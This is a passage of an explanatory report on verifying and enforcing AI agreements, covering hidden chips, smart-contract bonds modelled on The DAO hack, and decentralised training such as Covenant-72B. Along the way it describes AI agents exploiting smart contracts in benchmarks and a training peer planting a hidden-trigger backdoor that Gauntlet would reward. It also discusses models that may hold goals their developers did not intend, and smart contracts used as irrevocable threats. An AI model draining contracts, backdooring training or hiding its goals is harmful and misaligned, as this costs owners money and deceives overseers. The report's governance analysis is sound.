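These checks cover only the data centres that a state declares. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail, and that it gets less attention than monitoring known sites in the proposals they compare.

New chips are the easier problem, because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to their owners. If that worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

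The search would start with incomplete information about who owns AI chips and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI has found the sites that house only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

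Satellites can help find large sites because chips give off heat and big cooling plants are hard to hide. One automatic classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe with the time each site would need to reach two proposed limits if every chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second.

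| H100s at the site | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power and cooling plant | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling plant too big for the building | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 32 years | 116 days |

Real training runs more slowly than this, but the pattern is the same. The sites that could break a limit of 10²⁶ are mostly big enough to see, while a state could break a limit of 10²⁴ with the chips in one shipping container. Even the higher limit could be broken without detection if the owner hides the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The figure of 10,000 for open sites comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller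 ones.

Inspection gets harder over time. As developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation, a treaty has to lower its computing limit to keep covering the same dangers, and each reduction makes more hidden sites worth building.

### Watching research and the people who do it

One response is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could check compliance. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a draft treaty he and colleagues published in 2025, which would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. He lists 28 measures, most of which concern people, documents or code.

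Chip counts are little help here. A study that Scher cites found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas.

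People are easier to find than servers. Scher thinks that probably tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable models. He proposes rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American programme for people who report financial fraud. That programme gives them 10% to 30% of the money the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers in dictatorships might value asylum for their families more than money.

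A large secret project is hard to keep quiet. If each of 1,000 insiders has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With 50 insiders, it falls to 22%. AI is doing more of the work of AI research, so a secret project may soon need very few people, which would make whistleblowers less likely to catch violations that other checks miss. However, Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers.

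Other measures have precedents in arms control. Treaties from the 1970s onwards have allowed each side to watch the other with satellites and have banned interference with those satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. No state has used that right, so its value for AI is uncertain. The right might still deter cheating, but governments may be reluctant to accuse each other without strong evidence.

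Some of the 28 measures would be far more intrusive than a hash log. They include polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening, and software that records what researchers do on their work computers. An AI system could review a company's code and report only suspected violations, like the sniffer dog in Garfinkel's comparison, but inspectors would have to make sure it saw all the code and nobody had tricked it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without limits could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. A ban on certain ideas seems much easier to abuse in these ways than a limit on very large training runs.

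Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen once inspectors find a violation. Governments might have little time to decide, because the owner of a forbidden model can copy its weights without leaving a trace. A treaty could set the penalty in advance and even have a smart contract collect it, but someone would still have to report the inspectors' findings to the contract.

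## The DAO and smart contracts as enforcers of AI agreements

A smart contract that holds the penalty for breaking an AI agreement deters cheating only if the parties believe nobody can stop the payout. The best-known test of that belief came in 2016, when somebody took millions of dollars from a smart contract called The DAO and the people who ran Ethereum took the money back.

### A fund run by its own code

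A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its rules and money in smart contracts instead of relying on directors and a bank. Slock.it, a small blockchain company, designed The DAO as an investment fund without managers. Investors sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, and received voting tokens in return. Anyone who put down a refundable deposit could propose a project, the token holders would vote, and the contract would pay the winners. The most popular idea was Slock.it's own, a smart lock for people who rent out their homes.

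*Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) reports that between 10,000 and 20,000 people put about 12 million ether into The DAO in four weeks, or 14% of all the ether in existence. The funds all depended on some 900 lines of code. DuPont values them at $250 million, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission later put them at about $150 million.

The code had a mistake in the part that let investors leave:

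1. An investor asks to take out their share.
2. The contract sends the ether.
3. The contract reduces the investor's balance.

An investor on Ethereum can be another program, and that program can respond to the payment in step 2 by requesting to leave again. The contract has not reached step 3, so it uses the old balance and pays a second time. An account with 100 ether that repeats this 50 times withdraws 5,000 ether. Swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented this.

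People found the flaw in early June, before anyone had used it against The DAO. Slock.it was preparing a repair, but token holders had to review and vote for it before anyone could install it. The code was trustworthy because no one person could change it, but this also stopped anyone from fixing it in time. On 17 June someone took nearly 3.7 million ether, which was then worth around $50 million and made up about 30% of the fund.

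### How people overruled the code

The thief could not spend the money at once because The DAO made everyone who left it wait several weeks. Ethereum's leading developers met in a private chat and asked the big currency exchanges to stop trading ether. Some exchanges resisted before giving in. Someone claiming to be the thief circulated a letter arguing that the code was the contract's only terms and that he had merely used one of its features. DuPont found that a vocal minority of the community agreed with him, under the slogan "code is law".

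The remaining option was a hard fork, a new version of Ethereum's software that the old version does not accept, so everyone running the network has to choose between them. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind the software, that "no decision is the right one." The foundation said it could not decide alone and turned to the community.

The fork took effect on 20 July. It moved the ether from a list of accounts into a refund contract without changing the network's rules (Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*). About 85% of the miners, the computers that added new blocks at the time, joined the new version, according to Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*. The refund contract received about 12 million ether and had already returned 4.5 million of it to investors. Six days later the foundation committed to the new chain, citing a vote of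 ether holders among other signs of support (Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*).

A minority refused and kept using the old record, in which the thief still had the money. They called it Ethereum Classic and, in a declaration of independence, promised a blockchain free from third-party interference. Fortune (2016) reported that critics also saw conflicts of interest in the rescue.

People can therefore overrule a smart contract if enough of those who run the network agree to do so. They did this once, to the investors' benefit, but it means that two rival AI developers who deposit money on Ethereum are relying on thousands of strangers not to do it again.

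That is still a considerable obstacle for a cheat. The rescue took almost five weeks, split the network in two and happened when a seventh of the currency was at stake. No single developer could have forced through a change like that to save its own deposit. A government that could pressure most of the people running the network might be able to.

### Promises without a shared court

A developer in California and another in Beijing might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but not trust each other's courts. If they could exchange everything at the same moment, they would not need to trust each other, which is why spies and hostages are swapped on bridges. But a pause lasts for months, and whichever developer stops first risks the other carrying on.

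Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, uses a simple model to show when such deals are worth making. Each party can keep its promise at a cost c. The other party can pay m to check. If it complains, the accused has to spend z to prove to an outsider that it kept its word, or lose a penalty d. Keeping the promise pays only if the chance of a check is at least c/(d − z). Since checks cost money, the deal is worth signing only if its total value to both sides exceeds the total cost of keeping it multiplied by

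1 + m/(d − z).

Suppose a short pause costs each developer $50 million, a check costs $30 million, proof costs $100 million and the penalty is $400 million. The multiplier is 1.1, so the pause must be worth at least $110 million to the two developers combined. If proof cost $340 million, the pause would have to be worth $150 million. If proof still cost $100 million but the penalty rose to $1.6 billion, the pause would only have to be worth $102 million, because rare checks would then be enough of a deterrent.

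A smart contract helps most with collecting the penalty. The contract already holds the money, so the winner of a dispute doesn't have to sue a foreign company in a foreign court. Gans thinks blockchains can also make checking easier, because both sides can rely on the shared record. However, the technology doesn't make it easier to prove to an outsider what happened in the physical world.

The simplest arrangement is escrow. A buyer deposits the payment, and the contract releases it to the seller when, say, the shipping company records a delivery. If no delivery is recorded by the deadline, the contract refunds the buyer. An AI developer could pay a foreign company for training data or rented chips this way.

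Gans adapts an older idea from economics that can protect a buyer who receives worthless goods, which escrow doesn't do. For example, a buyer has agreed to pay $15 for goods worth $30 to her. If she says they are worthless, she returns them and gets $6 in compensation. If the seller thinks she is lying, he can challenge her. She then pays him $6 and must either keep the goods for $10 or return them for the $6 compensation. If she returns them, he also pays a $12 fine to a third party.

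If the goods are fine and the buyer lied, she will want to keep them, and she ends up paying $16 instead of $15. If they are worthless, she will return them, and the seller's challenge leaves him $12 down instead of $6. She therefore complains only when the goods are bad, and he challenges only when they are good, so nobody else has to inspect them. In laboratory tests that Gans cites, people worried about losing money through mistakes, but the version closest to this one worked well.

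This elegant method would suit a dispute over a dataset, but it relies on both parties knowing the truth. It would therefore fail for a pause in training, because a developer that has stopped doesn't know whether its rival has.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

Garfinkel notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has advocated smart contracts as a way to solve global collective action problems. A pause among many developers is one such problem. Suppose pausing costs each of ten developers $1 billion. Each developer that pauses makes the world safer, which is worth $300 million to all ten individually. If all of them pause, each comes out $2 billion ahead. But a developer that pauses alone loses $700 million, so nobody wants to go first.

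A conditional pledge removes that fear. Each developer deposits a bond in a contract that takes effect only if at least eight have signed by a set date. Otherwise the contract returns every deposit, so signing early costs almost nothing. If seven have signed, the eighth gains $1.4 billion by joining, because the pause won't happen without it.

The ninth developer has no such reason, because the pause will go ahead anyway and joining would mean paying $1 billion for an extra $300 million of safety. The organisers could require all ten signatures, which would make every developer's decision count but also give each one a veto. The choice probably depends on whether a pause with two holdouts would be worth having.

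An ordinary company could hold the money, as with the citizens' pledges in Garfinkel's survey, so a blockchain is useful only if the signatories cannot agree on a company.

A customer could also deposit the price of a thousand answers in a smart contract that pays the provider only after receiving valid zero-knowledge proofs that the promised model produced them. This is the cleanest use of smart contracts in AI, because the contract checks the proofs itself and nobody has to report which model was used.

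### Deals between AI systems, and with them

The parties to an agreement may one day be AI systems that act for companies or states. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, asks how such systems could make their promises believable. (*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* deals mainly with promises between AI systems, and leaves promises to humans aside.)

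In theory, AI systems could read each other's code. Suppose two players each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Normally both betray. But suppose each player instead submits a program that plays for it and can read the other's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

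Unlike that program, today's AI systems get their behaviour from billions of weights that nobody can read as a set of intentions. The essay points out that scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still mostly can't explain how they work. A much more capable system might be able to judge whether the others were sincere. The others could build one together as an arbitrator, but it might cost more than they would gain from trusting each other.

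A smart contract avoids this problem by separating the promise from the party that makes it. The other party doesn't have to understand its rival's mind if it can read a short public program that already holds the rival's money. But programs simple enough to read can express only simple promises. A clever party may also find a way to follow the program exactly while arranging everything outside it to its own advantage.

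Other researchers want to strike deals with AI systems directly. A company might offer a model something it values in return for admitting that it has goals its developers didn't intend, or for doing honest work on safety. Julian Stastny and colleagues see the lack of credible promises from humans as a basic obstacle. The model has no standing in court, and the employee who made the promise may leave the company.

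A contract could hold the reward and release it when several outside trustees agree that the model has done its part. But the model learns about the world mostly through the company. Developers already test models with invented documents and staged situations, and they could fake a blockchain too. The model would need a channel to the outside that the company doesn't control, and a careful company would refuse to give one to a model it suspects. Paying the model itself would also mean letting it own assets, which has its own risks. For now, a company's record of keeping its word to its models would probably be more convincing than any contract.

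### A bond against breaking a pause

A promise between two developers is easier to put into numbers. Suppose they agree not to train a larger model for a year, and each deposits a bond that it loses if it breaks the pause. Cheating would be worth $2 billion, and inspections would detect it with probability 0.25. The expected penalty has to exceed the gain:

0.25 × B > $2 billion, so B > $8 billion.

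Inspections also produce false alarms. If an honest developer has a 2% chance of losing its bond by mistake, cheating raises that chance by only 23 percentage points. The bond needed to deter cheating therefore rises from $8 billion to about $8.7 billion, and an honest developer can expect to lose 2% of it, or about $174 million.

The table uses the simpler calculation. Its last column assumes that one developer in ten cheats anyway.

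| Chance of detecting a cheat | Bond needed | Honest developer's expected loss | Share of forfeited bonds taken from honest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8 billion | $160 million | 42% |
| 50% | $4 billion | $80 million | 26% |
| 90% | $2.2 billion | $44 million | 17% |

Good inspectors therefore matter far more than a large bond. With weak inspections, more than two in five of the bonds the contract seized would belong to developers that had done nothing wrong, and few boards would sign on those terms. The risk to an honest developer also grows with each review. If reviews were quarterly and each had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the developer would have a 22% chance of losing its bond within three years.

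The contract must also specify what happens to a forfeited bond. If it goes to the rival, two honest developers' expected losses from mistaken forfeitures cancel out, since each is as likely to gain $8 billion as to lose it. But each could then gain $8 billion by making the other look guilty. Destroying the money or giving it to charity removes that incentive, but leaves the developer that kept its word without compensation.

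Leaving $8 billion idle would also cost $400 million a year at 5% interest, more than the expected loss from false alarms. If the bond is in ether and the price halves, the expected penalty falls to $1 billion and cheating becomes profitable again. The developers could instead deposit tokens pegged to the dollar, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them, often at a government's request, so the contract would depend on the sort of institution it was supposed to replace.

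The $2 billion is the weakest number in the example. If a developer thought the first company to build a certain model would earn $50 billion, the bond would have to be $200 billion, which hardly any company could deposit. No sum would deter a state that saw the model as a matter of survival.

Taking a developer's bond also cannot undo a dangerous model. The developer loses its money but keeps the weights, and once the whole bond is gone, it no longer deters further violations. A developer that wants the model badly enough may treat the bond as the price of building it. Penalizing early violations, such as refusing an inspection or starting an undeclared training run, would help because inspectors can still stop a model that is half trained. The contract could also take the bond in parts, so that the developer always has something left to lose, but each smaller penalty would deter less.

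Bonds of this kind look most useful for modest promises between companies, where cheating would gain a company a few months' sales. They would do much less to prevent the breaches people fear most.

### Who tells the contract that somebody cheated?

The contract takes the money when its oracle reports a breach. An oracle usually has several computers fetch the same information independently, then combines their answers. Allen and colleagues explain that this reproduces the source accurately as long as the share of dishonest computers stays below some limit, such as a third. But if the source is a mistaken inspection report, even honest computers will all report the same mistake.

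The reporters will also attract bribes. If a majority of nine reporters decides the fate of an $8 billion bond, a cheat could offer five of them $200 million each and save $7 billion. The reporters could post bonds of their own, but these would have to be very large to outweigh such an offer.

Newer oracles can prove something about a private web page without revealing the rest of it. Allen and colleagues give the example of a borrower who proves that her bank's website lists a credit score above 700. A developer could similarly use its electricity account to show that its data centres used less power during the pause than a large training run needs. The oracle can either read the page inside a secure enclave or hold part of the connection's key, with the developer holding the rest, so that the developer can't forge the page. This would be useful evidence, but it would not cover a data centre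 with a different supplier or an account in someone else's name.

Gans identifies a more basic problem, which is that evidence is useful only if whoever holds it wants to show it. In a pause, a developer that cheats holds the proof of its own breach, while an honest developer is left trying to prove that it did nothing.

One answer is to put the burden of proof on developers. Each would have to send the contract a signed report from its chips every week, and a missing report would count as a breach. This gives the developer, which holds the evidence, a reason to produce it. Enclaves can supply such reports, as can zero-knowledge proofs for small enough calculations, but only for chips that the developer has declared. An honest developer could also lose its bond if a power cut stopped its reports, so the contract would need a grace period, which a cheating developer could also use.

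Another answer is for the contract to hold the money while a jury of arbitrators hears both sides and decides. If each of five arbitrators has an independent 10% chance of wrongly convicting an honest developer, a majority will do so less than 1% of the time. On an $8 billion bond, the expected loss would fall from $160 million to about $70 million. However, the arbitrators' mistakes would not be fully independent, since all five would see the same evidence.

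Juries do work in small trades where everyone knows each other. DiMatteo, Cannarsa and Poncibò, in *Smart Contracts and Contract Law*, recall that New York's diamond dealers long settled disputes before trusted arbitrators. If a dealer ignored a ruling, others soon refused to trade with him. The companies that build the most capable AI models are few enough for a similar system, though they have much less practice trusting one another.

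With a jury in place, the contract no longer enforces the agreement by itself. It is an escrow account that releases money according to the jury's decision, and its only real advantage over a bank is that no single government can easily block the payout.

### Duties that don't reduce to code

The pause in the example was unrealistically clear. A real one would need terms specifying whether it covers retraining an existing model, copying a rival's model by training on its answers, or paying a company in a third country to do the work.

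Garfinkel observed that ordinary contracts can leave gaps like these for people to fill later, while smart contracts cannot. Smart contracts have done best with payments and transfers of ownership, where the law already consists of fixed "if this, then that" rules. DiMatteo and colleagues write that turning complex contracts into code with current technology "would be a disaster".

AI might expand what code can handle. Gans discusses "self-driving contracts", in which the parties state their aims and an AI system fills in the gaps as a judge would. A system that reads evidence well could cheaply rule on thousands of small disputes. But it seems a poor judge of agreements between AI developers, since one of them may have trained it and both know especially well how to write text that misleads a model.

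A hybrid contract is more practical. An ordinary written agreement defines the pause and names the arbitrators, while a smart contract holds the bonds and pays them out as the arbitrators direct. The agreement includes a clause under which its text prevails over the code if the two conflict. In principle, such a clause would have defeated the argument in the thief's 2016 letter that the DAO's code permitted taking the ether.

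The case for the smart contract is weaker because the United States and China both belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. The American and Chinese developers therefore have more law in common than the argument for code assumes. But the convention lets a court refuse an award that offends its country's public policy, and a court might do so in a dispute over frontier AI. The money held in the smart contract would then be useful, because the contract could pay it out without a court.

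States could interfere much earlier. DiMatteo and colleagues call escape from the law "mere illusion", and AI developers are among the easiest companies to reach because they have offices, directors and data centres. A government could forbid them to sign, order them to break the pause or jail the people who hold the keys. It might also treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. A contract that nobody can stop can still take a company's deposit, but it can't make the company disobey the government.

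### The same device can hold a threat

A court won't enforce a contract to harm somebody. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an agreement binding him to kill his hostages unless he is paid. But a smart contract runs without a judge who could refuse to enforce it. An AI developer could deposit $1 billion in a smart contract that pays whoever damages a rival's data centre unless the rival stops training by Friday, and could write the program so that even the developer can't cancel it.

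The essay gives some reason to hope that credible threats will be hard to make. Most ways of proving that a promise or threat is sincere need the other side's cooperation, and people have little interest in helping somebody threaten them. A victim may even refuse to read the message. Simple automatic devices are the exception, since anyone can see what they do. They are too crude for most complicated trades but good enough to carry out a threat of destruction.

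They can also go off by accident. During the Cold War, unusual weather and other surprises set off false warnings of attack, and people had to decide not to respond. With an automatic contract, nobody makes that decision. Allen and colleagues list rogue smart contracts among the dangers of combining AI with blockchains, and say that researchers still need to work out which threats are realistic. Anyone who builds standard tools for AI agreements should make threats harder to write than trades, although nobody has to use them on an open blockchain.

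### AI agents that rob contracts, and AI that proves them sound

The flaw in The DAO's code had been public for days before an attacker used it to drain funds. AI now finds such flaws cheaply. In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

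Some of those thefts may have appeared in the models' training data. On contracts robbed after that data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke into 56% and took up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best result was 2% and $5,000. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so the sums are a much less reliable measure of progress than the success rates.

The agents also examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of about $109 per flaw. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real thief found it independently and took about $1,000.

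Later models do better. On EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited more than 70% of the flaws, while GPT-5, released six months earlier, exploited about 32%.

A pause bond would be an unusually attractive target. Xiao and colleagues found that the proceeds of a theft depend mainly on how much the contract holds, and hardly at all on how complicated its code is. An $8 billion bond would hold more than a million times what those two new flaws were worth. The developers that signed the contract would have the most to gain from emptying it, and they would be among those best equipped to do so because they would own the most capable models in the world, including some they had not released.

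AI may also provide the best defence. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after first patching bugs in some of them. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4, which is a much larger job than verifying a smart contract of 900 lines.

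Such a proof begins with an exact statement, such as that no sequence of requests lets an investor withdraw more than their balance. It then shows that the statement holds for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Trying to prove that statement would have exposed The DAO's flaw before anybody invested. Now that proofs have become so much cheaper, developers would be reckless to put $8 billion into a contract without one.

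Programs that check proofs can also have bugs. Tristan Stérin, using Claude Opus 4.6, found seven ways to make Rocq, a widely used proof checker, accept a proof of something false. Rocq's maintainers have fixed these bugs. Checking a proof with several independent checkers reduces the risk further.

A wrong statement of what the code should do is harder to guard against. The Terra blockchain collapsed in 2022, losing about $45 billion in value within a week. Its currency UST was supposed to stay at one dollar because holders could always swap it for a dollar's worth of a second currency, Luna. When people lost confidence in both currencies, the swaps sped up the fall. The code ran as written, so a proof that it matched its specification would not have prevented the collapse.

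For an agreement to pause AI development, the developers could prove that the contract pays out if and only if three of five named arbitrators sign a finding of breach. The proof would assume that nobody can forge those signatures, an assumption that looked less safe by the end of 2026. It also would not show whether the arbitrators were right.

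## AI trained and run on networks without an owner

A few projects use blockchains to pay strangers to train AI models together over the internet. The participants use their own computers, and in the most open projects anyone with suitable hardware can join. The largest such project to finish a model, Covenant-72B, released a language model with 72 billion weights in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text.

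Training normally happens inside one data centre because the chips have to combine their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

### How strangers trained Covenant-72B

Each participant, or peer, keeps a full copy of the model on a server with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The peers repeat a cycle much like the one hospitals use in federated learning:

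1. Each peer trains its copy on its own share of the text for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes.
2. It works out how much each weight has changed, compresses the result and uploads this update to online storage.
3. A computer called a validator scores the updates and picks up to 20 of them.
4. Every peer downloads the chosen updates and applies their average, so that all the copies match again.

The next set of weights is θ − (α/R) Σ Δ_r, where θ is the old set, Δ_r is the compressed update from peer r (its old weights minus its new ones), R is the number of chosen peers, and α is a step size that the team kept at 1 for most of the run.

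The compression cuts the data each peer sends by a factor of about 146. A peer divides its weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 12 bits for each change's position and 2 bits for a rough value. That averages 14 bits for every 64 weights, compared with 2,048 bits if the peer sent every change in full.

The peer keeps the changes it didn't send and adds 95% of them to the next round's changes. Suppose four weights change by 8, 3, −1 and 2, and the peer can send only the largest change. It sends the 8 and carries over 2.85, −0.95 and 1.9 for the other three. If the next round's changes are 1, 3, 0 and 2, the second weight's total is 2.85 + 3 = 5.85, which is now the largest, so the peer sends it. Small but persistent changes therefore reach the shared model a few rounds late.

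At this rate each update is about 2 gigabytes, and a peer may have to download 19 of them. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds a round, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. They also give a download limit of 500 megabits a second, but downloading 19 updates at that speed would take ten minutes, so the peers probably had connections several times faster. Such connections are common in data centres but rare in homes.

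### Checking the work and paying for it

A stranger who is paid for updates may send useless ones or copy someone else's, so the validator scores them with a system called Gauntlet. It measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying a peer's update, and gives higher scores to updates that help more. Testing every peer in full would take too long, so Gauntlet tests some each round, runs quick checks on the rest, and keeps a running ranking.

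To catch copying, Gauntlet compares how much a peer's update improves the model on the text assigned to that peer with how much it improves the model on other text. An update from a peer that really trained on its assigned text should help more with that text. If the update helps more with other text, the peer's score is negative. Gauntlet also rescales every update to a typical size, so that no peer can dominate the average by sending enormous numbers.

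The payments come from Bittensor, a blockchain that continually issues its own currency, TAO, and divides it among projects called subnets. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3, where peers earned rewards according to their scores. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them, so another peer was usually available to replace one that left.

This clever check takes little computation, but it tests whether an update is useful, not whether the peer who sent it is honest. A peer could send an update that improves ordinary predictions and also trains the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. Gauntlet would probably reward that update. A zero-knowledge proof of each peer's training could show that the peer had followed the rules, but producing one would take far too much computation.

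The finished model was respectable by the standards of 2023. It answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released that year, got 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. Two earlier models trained over the internet did far worse. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Nous Research's Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would get.

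### How far behind the frontier?

Macrocosmos, another developer on Bittensor, later began training Orion-100B, which is larger than Covenant-72B, with 100 billion weights. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that Macrocosmos split the model into 16 parts, so that each participant needed only one graphics chip, at $1.25 an hour. He estimates that a Covenant peer costs about $50 an hour, which very few volunteers can afford. But the Orion-100B run lasted only about two days, on 48 chips in five American data centres, and strangers could not join. At 9,000 tokens a second, it would have taken nearly four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

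Pluralis Research opened a similar design to the public. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. They processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster with the same computing power would have.

The usual estimate of the computation in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The table gives this estimate for each of the five runs.

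| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | The developer |
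| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone a gatekeeper program admits |

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these efforts had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the gap would close in five and a half years.

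The faster trend does not seem to have held in 2026. Twenty times the computation of Consilience would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a larger model, with a trillion weights. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a conventional model of that size would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 250 times as many as Covenant-72B. The organisers would first need to find many more chips.

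Epoch AI also thinks chips are the main constraint, since better compression can probably deal with the slow connections. It compares the networks with Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment, and that much money would buy enough AI chips for a frontier training run. But they mine because it pays, and a training network would have to offer them a comparable return. Allen and colleagues complain that projects in decentralised training have mostly shown that it is possible, without carefully comparing its cost with that of ordinary training.

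Adding more participants also wastes computation, because their copies of the model diverge between updates. Epoch AI estimates that a training run spread over 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

### Rules written for large data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can regulate frontier training fairly easily because a few companies do it in places that are hard to hide. Covenant-72B used about one two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations in the hypothetical treaty rule, so a limit at that level wouldn't affect such projects for some years. A limit of 10²⁴, like the one in Scher's draft treaty, could affect them sooner, because Covenant-72B reached almost half of that. It did so with about 17 servers working at a time, and a single server isn't visible in a satellite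 image.

However, a training run on a public blockchain is about the easiest kind to find, because its organisers advertise for participants and anyone can look up who is getting paid. Authorities would have more trouble stopping it. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would use the same compression among its own small sites, without a blockchain.

Reinforcement learning may spread across distant computers faster than the rest of training. In this stage, the model writes many attempted answers to problems, and software scores them and adjusts the weights. The computers that write the answers don't need to be near one another, and they can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines. Writing the answers took four times as much computation as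 adjusting the weights, so a rule that counted only the chips adjusting the weights would miss most of the computation.

Companies that build these networks still do some of their training in data centres. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central location. Nous Research's network, Psyche, uses the Solana blockchain for coordination, but the model Hermes 4.3 received its final training on machines in data centres, according to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company announced the end of the Consilience run and said it would concentrate on making useful models.

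### Who could switch the network off?

"Without an owner" is also an exaggeration for most of these networks. Covenant-72B depended on the validator that chose the updates and on storage from Cloudflare, an American company. For Pluralis-8B, a single program, the Authorizer, admitted every machine, and Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored the model. A court order to any of these companies would at least have interrupted the training run.

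A month after Covenant-72B came out, Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, took his company off Bittensor and called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". He accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of cutting off payments to Covenant AI's subnets and selling its coins to put pressure on it. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that Steeves did not answer the claim that he effectively controls the three-person group that approves upgrades to the network. TAO lost 15% of its value on the day Dare left.

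Subnet 3 continued without its builder, though. Renamed Teutonic, it has produced a model with 10 billion weights, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* provides the starting point for a much larger model, whose weights are still random numbers. No one could recall Covenant-72B either, because Covenant AI had published its weights for anyone to download. A regulator that shut down the company would therefore have stopped neither the subnet nor the model.

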